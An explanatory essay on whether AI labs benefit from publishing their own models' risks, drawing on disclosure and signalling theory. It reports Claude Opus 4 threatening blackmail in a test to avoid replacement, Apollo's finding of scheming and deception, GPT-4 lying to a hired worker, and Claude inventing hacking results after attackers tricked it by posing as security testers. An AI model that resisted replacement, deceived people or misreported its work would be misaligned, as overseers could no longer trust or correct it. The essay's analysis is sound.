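# Do AI companies gain by publicising the risks of their own models?

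## What labs disclose about their own risks, and the claim that it pays

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They publish a good deal about the dangers of their own models. They release the results of tests in which a model behaved badly, report crimes that people committed with it, and warn that it might help someone build a weapon. "Self-disclosure" means a lab publishing the risks, failures or dangerous capabilities of its own models, whether by choice or because the law requires it. Critics say that labs do this because it benefits them. Defenders say that the labs are being honest, and that doing so is expensive for them.

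Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest example of a company that warns about the technology it sells. In September 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes such as the destabilising of whole societies. Two months later the company was worth $183 billion, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* described safety and transparency as the centre of its brand. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported the founders' reason for building technology they fear. They argued that nobody can lead on safety through theory and white papers alone, so a company that wants to lead has to build advanced models. That explains why worried people might run an AI company,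 but not why they would publicise their worries or what they gain by it.

### Five kinds of disclosure

Labs publish much of this material in two types of document. One is the system card, a report released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to more than 120 pages and covers refusals of harmful requests, bias, child safety, knowledge of biological weapons and skill at hacking. It is also the first from Anthropic to include an "alignment assessment", a set of tests for deception, hidden goals and other unintended behaviour.

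A safety framework is a lab's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and that other leading labs followed with their own. Under this policy, Anthropic tests a new model, compares the results with set thresholds, assigns the model an AI Safety Level (ASL) and puts in place the protections for that level. The system card then reports the tests and the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, so the company judges its own models. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted in May 2025 that a lab could change or drop such a policy at will and would face no outside penalty for breaking it, apart from damage to its reputation.

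Self-disclosures come in at least five kinds, and they differ a good deal in how far anyone should trust them.

A **dangerous-capability warning** tells the public what harm a model might enable. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the model had done better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons, and that someone might use it to try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic's formal claim was weaker. It had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for the stricter ASL-3 protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not rule this out. Kaplan said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky."

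A **test finding** reports how a model behaved in an experiment. The same system card contains the best-known example. Anthropic's testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they suggested that the replacement had different values. Earlier models also made such threats, but less often.

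Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 strongly preferred milder means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and that the testers had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The 84 per cent figure is therefore the rate of blackmail when the model has a motive, a secret to use and no other way to avoid replacement, not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) told its readers that the scenario was fictional, though it led with the finding that the model often "resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced".

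A **misuse report** describes what outsiders did with a model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes a spying operation by a group that Anthropic named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. The operators persuaded Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

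Anthropic said it published the case to help others strengthen their defences, but it named no victims and left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could have looked for in their own systems. It said it had informed the authorities, industry partners and the organisations affected, so some of them may have received more detail. The public had to take nearly all of the account on trust, including the speed of the attack. Anthropic's accompanying blog post first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, and the company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

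An **incident report** describes a lab's own failures. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

A **risk factor** is a passage in a securities filing that warns investors of something that could harm the company. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that any company preparing to sell shares on Wall Street has to disclose such risks. Blackmail appears again, in different wording, in the registration statement, or S-1, that Anthropic filed in the autumn of 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing as also warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic told investors that future models might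 show "behaviour resembling blackmail", and that it was not alleging that Claude currently behaved this way.

| Kind of disclosure | Example | Who can check it | Voluntary or required | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability warning | Opus 4 and biological weapons, May 2025 | The lab and the testers it invites | Voluntary in 2025; partly required in California since 2026 | Governments, press, customers |
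| Test finding | Opus 4 and blackmail, May 2025 | Outside researchers, in part, by running similar scenarios | As above | Researchers, press |
| Misuse report | GTG-1002, November 2025 | The lab, the victims and the authorities | Mostly voluntary | Security teams, governments, press |
| Incident report | Breaches during tests, July 2026 | The organisations affected, and investigators with access | Mixed; California requires reports of the gravest to the state | Those affected, regulators, the public |
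| Risk factor | Anthropic's S-1, autumn 2026 | Regulators and courts, mostly after the event | Required | Investors |

The column on legal duty matters because a lab that must publish something deserves neither suspicion nor praise merely for publishing it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats system cards as voluntary, which was true of the cards it discusses. In spring 2025, critics faulted Google and OpenAI for publishing cards late or not at all, but no law required them to do better. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and a report with each new frontier model. They still have wide discretion over tone, detail and emphasis, and much of the critics' case concerns those choices.

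### The claim that danger sells

The critics' argument descends from an earlier one about critics of technology themselves. In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology in society at Virginia Tech, posted an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He complained that a scholar who warns that some product will control people's minds has accepted the seller's claim that the product works. The essay's main idea was "criti-hype", which the computer scientist Yann LeCun, recommending the essay, defined as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a technology while "feeding on and mirroring the hype from the advocates of said technology" (LeCun, 2023). Vice later built a podcast episode around the idea.

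The idea of criti-hype changes when applied to a lab's own warnings, because the seller makes the boast and the criticism in the same statement and knows far more about the product than a scholar would. LeCun's definition also includes the word "imagined", so calling a warning criti-hype in that sense assumes that the warning is false.

Critics made the claim more bluntly in 2026. Emily Bender, a faculty associate of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, told the BBC that the alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) repeats her charge that they draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour. In May, Brian Phillips of The Ringer, whom Jim Naureckas of the media watchdog FAIR quotes at length, wrote about Anthropic's decision to withhold its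 Claude Mythos model from the public. Phillips observed that Ford does not launch a pickup truck with speeches about how lethal it will make the roads. He argued that AI companies can do the equivalent because they sell a story of world-changing power, and that a product that might end humanity can support a trillion-dollar valuation when one that is useful but buggy cannot. Anthropic's decision had a precedent in OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019.

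The strongest version of the claim does not require anyone to lie. A model that can help an attacker can generally help a paying customer, and the labs say so themselves. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told CBS News that the abilities needed for a biological weapon are usually the ones that help make vaccines. At the end of the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic justified continuing to release models that people can misuse in this way by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence. So a warning about a model's dangers also tells customers how capable it is. The lab chooses the evidence and writes the account, outsiders can verify little of it, and journalists spread it more widely than they would an advertisement. People who are preoccupied with extinction also give less attention to whether the model's answers are correct.

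The best single piece of evidence that labs disclose selectively comes from Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, and lied to him that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold the story on television as proof that AI can manipulate people. Quanta Magazine checked the transcripts of the Alignment Research Center, the group that ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human for a task involving such puzzles and to use the name Mary Brown. They had also given it a credit card, typed its messages to the worker and prompted it when it lost track of the task. GPT-4 invented the excuse, but the researchers came up with the plan, and according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's card left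 out their role.

Anthropic's account of the blackmail test looks much more candid than that, because anyone who reads it can see that the test was contrived. That candour may not help much once people retell the story. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate who helped to found the field, told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it did not want its makers to shut it down. He told Quanta Magazine that he had relied on a paragraph in the Claude 4 system card. The magazine traced the story to experiments by the testing firm Apollo Research, in which people had ordered the model to pursue its goal at all costs.

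### The reply from sincerity, and from tobacco

Defenders answer that people at the labs believe their own warnings. In October 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture its regulators. Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, responded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it" and that the quarrel reflected a real philosophical divide over the technology. Albergotti is an experienced reporter, but he relied on his sense for corporate nonsense and offered no internal documents, without which sincerity is hard to establish. His judgement still deserves some weight because the cynical reading would have been easier to print.

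A company can benefit from publicising risks that its employees sincerely worry about. In the same article, Albergotti cites Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely concerned but considers the company hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem and its example makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI. Neither man mentions that investors and recruits choose between companies. If they favour those whose leaders talk about enormous power and danger, such leaders will end up running the largest labs, even if they all mean what they say.

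Amodei defended talking about AI's risks in a November 2025 interview on the CBS programme 60 Minutes. He said that AI companies could otherwise end up like the cigarette and opioid makers, who knew of dangers and did not talk about them. The historical record supports this description of the tobacco industry. According to Nautilus (2026), industry leaders told Congress in 1994 that they did not think cigarettes were addictive, and executives first acknowledged the hazards of smoking under oath in January 1998, about four decades after learning of them.

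The tobacco example is a strong argument against silence, but weaker evidence about whether speaking up harms a company. The executives' admission in 1998 was true, but they also had a selfish reason to make it, because the industry was desperate to repair its reputation, and their companies went on selling cigarettes afterwards.

### Motive, effect and truth

The debate mixes at least four questions: whether the lab gained by the disclosure, from whom it gained, whether that gain was the reason for the disclosure, and whether the warning was true. Sales, hiring, share prices and the text of laws can help show whether a lab gained. To judge its reasons, one would want internal records, or cases where the lab was candid even though this plainly cost it money. Checking whether a warning is true requires tests that outsiders can repeat, and sometimes waiting. Amodei made roughly this last point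 to CBS News when it raised the charge of "safety theater". He said that some of the claims can be verified now, that others depend on the future, and that "we're not always gonna be right".

Most of the bad arguments in this debate use the answer to one question to answer another. A Quanta Magazine essay suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy". The essay guesses at the motive from the effect. It gives no separate evidence for the motive, and little for the effect beyond the gasps of audiences. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they infer that a warning is sound because the staff who give it are sincere, since honest people often misjudge risks, especially risks that make their own work seem important.

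Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, handles this better than most. He retells the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but his boy is selling shares in Wolf Inc. and hopes to win the contract for dealing with wolves. He then reminds readers that in the fable the wolf came. Ingram thinks that Anthropic oversells its models and also that Mythos may be as dangerous as the company claims, and the two views are compatible.

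The blackmail finding shows that commercial gain, motive and the soundness of a result are separate questions. If orders for Claude had risen in the week of the headlines, the rise would be consistent with researchers publishing out of worry, a press office seeing an opening, or both, since a company of that size has no single motive. It also wouldn't show how Claude behaves outside the test. If another laboratory reran the scenario and got 84 per cent again, the number would be sound, but readers would still be wrong to take it to mean that Claude blackmails people.

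The card contains one passage that a pure advertisement would probably have left out. Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to examine an early version of Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally". Anthropic blamed this largely on a flaw that made the early version too obedient to harmful instructions. It said it believed the final model behaved roughly like others already in use, though it had no results from the same tests on that model. Publishing Apollo's advice is some evidence of candour. A cynic could reply that some buyers would be impressed by Apollo's other finding, that the early version engaged in "strategic deception more than any other frontier model" it had studied.

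The claim also has to specify who the gain comes from, because a statement that impresses an investor may frighten a hospital, a parent or a senator. Phillips acknowledges that talk of danger may make people hate the industry even while it makes the product seem important. Any gain has to be measured against what would have happened had the lab kept quiet, which depends on whether outsiders would have found the problem anyway and on how customers and regulators would have interpreted the silence.

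## When a firm gains by revealing bad news

Whether a lab gains by publishing a bad result depends on what people would have believed if it had said nothing. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, with salesmen, warranties and job applicants in mind. They found that an unflattering disclosure can benefit a firm if silence would look even worse, or if disclosing costs the firm so much that only a good firm would do it.

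### How silence comes to mean the worst

Suppose many firms sell a product, and each knows the quality of its own, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers cannot see quality, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can either prove its quality at no cost or say nothing.

If every firm said nothing, buyers would pay 0.5, the average quality. Every firm with a quality above 0.5 would do better to prove it. Once those firms have done so, buyers know that a silent firm's quality is between 0 and 0.5, and they pay 0.25. Firms between 0.25 and 0.5 then prefer to disclose too, after which buyers pay the remaining silent firms 0.125, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when every firm but the worst has disclosed and buyers take silence to mean a quality of zero.

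Sanford Grossman published the argument in a 1981 paper on warranties. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, presented it as a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer, and credited Grossman with essentially the same reasoning. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but he may not lie. A sensible buyer allows for this, so if the salesman claims that the product "meets or exceeds" some standard, the buyer can guess that it does not exceed the standard by much.

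A salesman can always reveal everything, so he will be vague only if the buyer then thinks at least as well of the product as he would if he knew the truth. But a rational buyer's opinions are right on average. If vagueness made some products look better than they are, it would make others look worse, and the sellers of those would reveal the truth instead. So vagueness can't make any product look better than it is, and the buyer ends up knowing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that anything a salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

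In this model, a firm will publish bad news even if it doesn't value candour. A firm with a quality of 0.3, well below average, still discloses because it would earn less by staying silent. The equivalent for a lab would be to publish a mediocre safety result so that nobody assumes the result was appalling.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact he heard. This is closer to how people read a system card of more than 120 pages. Few get past the summary and the headlines, so it matters a great deal what the lab puts there. A reader following the buyer's rule would assume that the rest of the card is no better than the worst fact in the parts they read.

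### When disclosure costs something

Unravelling is complete only when speaking is free. Robert Verrecchia added a cost in 1983, thinking of information that a firm's competitors could use. Suppose that disclosure costs 0.2 in the example above, and let *t* be the quality of a firm that does not mind whether it speaks. If it speaks, it earns *t* − 0.2. If it stays silent, buyers group it with all the firms between 0 and *t* and pay the average, *t*/2. The firm is indifferent when

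*t* − 0.2 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.4.

Firms with quality above 0.4 disclose, and the others stay silent and earn 0.2 each. A firm at 0.45 is below average but still gains by proving its quality, because it earns 0.25 after the cost of disclosure. A firm at 0.3 would earn only 0.1 by disclosing. The threshold is twice the cost, so no firm discloses once the cost reaches 0.5.

When disclosure has a cost, a firm's silence no longer proves that its product is among the worst. Half of the silent firms in the example have products that score between 0.2 and 0.4, which are mediocre rather than terrible. A lab that says little about a biological-weapons test may be hiding a bad result, or it may not want to publish instructions for making a weapon. Disclosure also takes researchers' time, and it can reveal details that a rival could copy and evidence that a plaintiff could use.

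Lowering the cost of disclosure is therefore one way to get more of it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that labs send commercially sensitive information about development only to governments, and information about risks and safeguards also to other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive these reports only if they contributed their own. In Verrecchia's terms, the restricted audience lowers the cost of disclosure, and access to rivals' reports rewards it. If the cost in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the firms between 0.2 and 0.4 would start to disclose. However, the public would not see most of what they disclosed, so it could infer hardly any more from a firm's silence than before.

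### Where unravelling breaks down

The argument assumes that buyers can check what they hear. Milgrom had in mind product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. He acknowledged that his model goes further by assuming that the buyer can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Labs come much closer to making their claims checkable than to showing that they have left nothing out. A reader of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 could not have noticed the gap that Quanta Magazine found in the TaskRabbit story. A law that requires a report with every new model makes a missing report obvious, but it helps much less with omissions within a report.

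A firm may also not know its own risks. Milgrom suggested modelling this but left it aside, and Ronald Dye took it up in 1985. A lab that never tested a model for some danger has nothing to report, and a lab that tested it and disliked the result can pretend to be in the same position. Suppose that half of all firms do not know their quality, that buyers cannot tell which, and that disclosure is free again. A silent firm is then either ignorant, with an expected quality of 0.5, or informed and hiding something below the threshold *t*. Buyers pay the average over both groups, and setting that average equal to *t* gives

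*t* = (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*), so *t* is about 0.41.

Unravelling is only partial, because every informed firm worth less than 0.41 stays silent. It then looks the same as an uninformed firm and is valued at 0.41, which is far more than the worst of these firms are worth.

In Dye's model, a lab has no reason to avoid testing, because it can always hide the result. Real labs do have a reason, because running a test creates a result that a court or a whistleblower can later expose. A lab that has already run the test and expects a leak has a reason to disclose the result first, and research on confessing first examines how much that helps.

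Finally, the audience may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. If unravelling worked, senders would reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 when shown nothing.

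Senders revealed high numbers but withheld low ones. Withholding benefited them because many receivers were not sceptical enough about a blank unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. If a receiver treats a blank as a 3, the average of the five numbers, every sender holding a 1 or a 2 gains by staying silent. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. The senders' beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average and closely matched how much the senders withheld, so the senders seem to have knowingly exploited the receivers' credulity.

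The game leaves out rival sellers, journalists and regulators, who can all point out what a firm has not disclosed. Its result on feedback matters most for AI. People who use a chatbot every day soon learn about its ordinary mistakes, whatever the maker says. They get almost no feedback on whether it could help someone make a pathogen, so on that subject they resemble the game's credulous receivers. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". Specialists need less help, and they noticed the late and missing system cards of 2025. Unravelling therefore puts some pressure on a lab that cares what specialists think. The general public probably adds much less, because it sees headlines only about the labs that publish.

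### Costly signals and cheap talk

Unravelling applies to facts that a firm can prove. A lab that says "we take safety seriously" is describing its intentions, which it cannot prove in this way. Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job markets described how people can signal qualities that others cannot observe. Employers cannot see talent, so talented workers get an education to show it, and the signal works because education is harder for less talented workers.

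The same reasoning applies to a lab that delays a product for the sake of safety. Say that the delay would cost any lab 15 in lost sales, in whatever unit. A careful lab wants a slower race for its own sake and values that at 9, so its net cost is 6. A careless lab sees no value in a slower race and bears the whole 15. If a reputation for care is worth 10, the careful lab delays and the careless one does not, and observers can tell them apart. The condition for this separation is

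careful firm's cost < benefit of being believed < careless firm's cost.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect labs with better reputations for safety to attract talented staff and customers more easily. They call this a probable incentive and did not measure it.

A statement that a lab can make without any loss, known as cheap talk, fails the test because both kinds of lab gain 10 by making it. Both therefore make it, and observers learn nothing from it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, starts from the same difficulty, that a person struggles to convey private information credibly when others know she has a reason to misstate it.

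Companies that boast about AI provide some evidence of this. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) studied non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. It scored each company's talk about AI from the keywords in its financial reports and the exaggeration in its investor slides, then compared this with its patents, capitalised AI assets and technical staff pay. Talk did not significantly predict later investment. Shares in the companies that exaggerated most had unusually high returns in the three to six months after disclosure and unusually low returns over the following six. Long-term investors who visited companies in person were better at spotting the exaggeration and sold their shares.

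Wen and Guo's paper is a preprint, relies on an AI model to judge what counts as exaggeration, and studies boasts rather than warnings. Its findings still fit the theory. The boasts moved prices for a while, and the investors who saw through them were those who went to look for themselves.

The best-known attempt to apply the theory to AI labs is *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backs down or fails to deliver. This is broader than Spence's idea, in which the signal is costly whether or not the sender keeps its word. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, and a careless lab could try to imitate each of them.

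| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example from AI | How a careless lab could imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks the promise | Public commitments to test models | Promise, then break the promise once attention has moved on |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Pay, if it is rich enough |
| Instalment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | Start, then stop |
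| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of the cost recoverable later | Investment in more interpretable models | Choose safety work that also improves the product |

The last row describes much of what labs call safety research. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was on improving the human feedback that labs use in training. The main technique in that field began as safety research and also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. Such work may do a lot for safety, but it is a weak signal that a lab cares about safety, because a lab that cared only about sales would pay for it too. Only one paper involved building deliberately misbehaving models to study deception, and none dealt with the risks of AI systems interacting with one another.

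### The delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* compared two actions by AI labs, one of which was OpenAI's publication of a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. The paper found that researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received the card well, but that it did less to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a modest "research preview", but the launch set off a rush in which Google created a fast track through its safety and ethics reviews.

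The other was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The authors interpret this as an instalment cost. In their view, Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up possible revenue to avoid setting off the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to provoke.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, though she wrote it in her role at CSET. Citing media reports, Axios (2023) described the paper as one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board removed and then reinstated that November. Praising a rival while on OpenAI's board went against Toner's own interests to some extent, so by her own theory her praise is more believable than the same praise from an Anthropic investor.

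Amodei has since told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race, NDTV reported. He also said the choice had clearly hurt Anthropic's business, because the company lost the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

The delay comes closer to meeting Spence's condition than a press release does, but it may still fall short. A company would also hold back a product that was not ready. Outsiders in 2022 could not see that Anthropic had held back a release, so the delay could work as a signal only once they heard about it, and much of the explanation for it comes from Anthropic. The size of the sacrifice is uncertain too. Losing the lead in consumer AI looks like an enormous loss now that chatbots are popular, but the strength of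 the signal depends on the loss Anthropic expected at the time. If OpenAI itself thought of ChatGPT as a modest preview, Anthropic may not have expected to lose much. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic would give up something for its stated aims, but how much remains unclear.

Later acts of restraint raise similar problems. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected technology partners access to the model, which it did not intend to release to the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic loses sales by withholding the model, but the card costs it little, at least where outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost sales through the partners or a later release, which would make the cost reducible.

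When OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, Toner called it a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that there was no assurance they would, given market pressure. A pause that follows a public embarrassment is also weaker evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company under scrutiny would pause too.

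### One warning and two audiences

Milgrom's buyer ranks everything on a single scale from bad to good, but a warning about an AI model does not fit on one. When a lab announces that its model can break into computer systems, an investor may conclude that the model is powerful and a regulator that it is hazardous. The investor and the regulator belong to different communities. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to AI developers' shows of good intent, makes the general point that a signal gets its meaning from how a community uses it, beyond what the words literally say.

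Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a warning should change an investor's estimate of how likely a lab is to have a very capable model. If 20 of 100 labs have one, an investor who knows nothing else about a lab puts the chance at 20 per cent. Labs with very capable models find more to warn about, so this example assumes that 80 per cent of them issue a warning, compared with 20 per cent of the others. That makes 16 warnings from the 20 capable labs and 16 from the other 80. Half of all warnings come from capable labs, so a warning raises the investor's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent.

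This happens whether or not the lab is sincere, and it gives less capable labs a reason to issue warnings too. If 80 per cent of them do, they issue 64 warnings, while the capable labs still issue 16. The chance that a warning comes from a capable lab is then 16 in 80, or 20 per cent, the same as the investor's starting estimate.

| Share of less capable labs that warn | Investor's estimate after a warning | Investor's estimate after silence |
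|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

In the right-hand column, a mild form of unravelling returns. As long as few of the less capable labs warn, a capable lab that kept quiet would look like one of them, so it has a reason to warn even if it dislikes the publicity. As more of the less capable labs start to warn, the reward for warning and the penalty for silence both disappear. The warnings may still be true, but they no longer help an investor choose between labs.

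Regulators can run the same calculation with "hazardous" in place of "capable". If the numbers are the same, the warning also raises their estimate by 30 percentage points. Suppose that a lab would gain $10 billion if investors were certain that its model was very capable, and would lose $4 billion to new rules if regulators were certain that it was hazardous. A 30-point rise in both estimates then gains the lab $3 billion and loses it $1.2 billion. If stricter rules would cost it $14 billion, the same warning would leave it $1.2 billion worse off overall. Whether a lab gains by publicising danger therefore depends partly on how much it expects to lose from regulation. The regulators' response may not even hurt the lab, since a lab that seems to be dealing with the danger can weaken the demand for a law. Economists have modelled this as pre-emption by self-regulation.

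The gain also depends on what people already believe. An investor who is 90 per cent sure that a lab has a very capable model moves only to 97 per cent on hearing the warning. Fear-mongering should therefore help a lab whose abilities are in doubt much more than an acknowledged leader. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, because the labs with the most famous warnings were already among the best known. A leader may still gain if each new model renews doubts about whether it still leads, or if the warning reaches people who have never followed the industry. TPI Media Group suggested one such moment in a report on Mythos, noting that awe at Anthropic's technology would add to the company's appeal if it soon sold shares to the public.

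Outside test results are more likely to stay informative than a lab's own warnings, because other labs cannot copy them at will. If independent testers confirm the dangerous ability in 80 per cent of capable models and wrongly report it in 5 per cent of the others, a confirmed warning raises the investor's estimate that the model is capable from 20 to 80 per cent, however many labs want the same result. Kolt and colleagues expect that verification would also give less cautious developers a reason to invest more in safety, because they would face closer scrutiny. Outside tests protect less well against copied warnings if the lab picks the testers, limits their access or decides whether to publish their findings.

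Forgoing revenue signals care only while the benefit of being believed is smaller than the revenue a careless lab would lose by doing the same. In the example of the delay, the benefit was 10 and the careless lab's cost was 15. If an approaching share sale raised the value of a reputation for care to 20, the careless lab would delay too, and observers could no longer tell it from the careful one. An act of restraint that was convincing from a small start-up in 2022 may be weaker evidence when a company with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake repeats it.

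On this theory, a lab's choice of which dangers to publicise is also evidence of its motives. A lab that wanted mainly to impress investors would publicise dangers that show its model is skilled, such as hacking, and keep quiet about mundane defects that make the product look unreliable. By that standard, Anthropic's admission that Claude invented findings during the GTG-1002 attack is better evidence of candour than its figure for how much of the work Claude did. The admission could still help Anthropic with regulators, though, because a hacking tool that makes things up sounds less alarming to them.

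## Danger warnings as evidence of a powerful product

A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release gives up sales, which makes the claim more believable than a warning alone. The lab also keeps the model away from nearly everyone who could test the claim. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, wrote that fear had turned out to be "the ultimate sales pitch". PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for the public relations trade, suggests that this might work because limited access can make a product feel more important and the company look responsible.

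The labs can fairly answer that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, so they often warn about progress that nobody outside can observe. Such a warning sounds equally like a sales pitch whether or not it is true.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. The company called its decision to hold the model back an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

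OpenAI backed the warning with a technical paper, record scores on several language tests and samples of the model's writing. It disclosed that it had picked the samples by hand. On familiar topics, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version 8 per cent of the full size. Outsiders therefore could not fully verify the results, as VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* complained. The digital rights group EFF worried about the risks of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

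Within a day of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, critics were calling it marketing. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that many academics were saying the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it secret except to generate media hype. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, disagreed that the model was nothing special. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it, and he thought that showing what is possible is perhaps the most important step in developing a technology.

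Howard estimated that training a copy of OpenAI's model would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps double that with trial and error, so withholding it would give everyone a couple of months to prepare. He thought the most likely misuse was a disinformation campaign by a foreign government, which withholding the model would not stop. It would also keep the model from small organisations that might have built defences. Howard concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

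OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages and gave research partners early access to the larger versions. Partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
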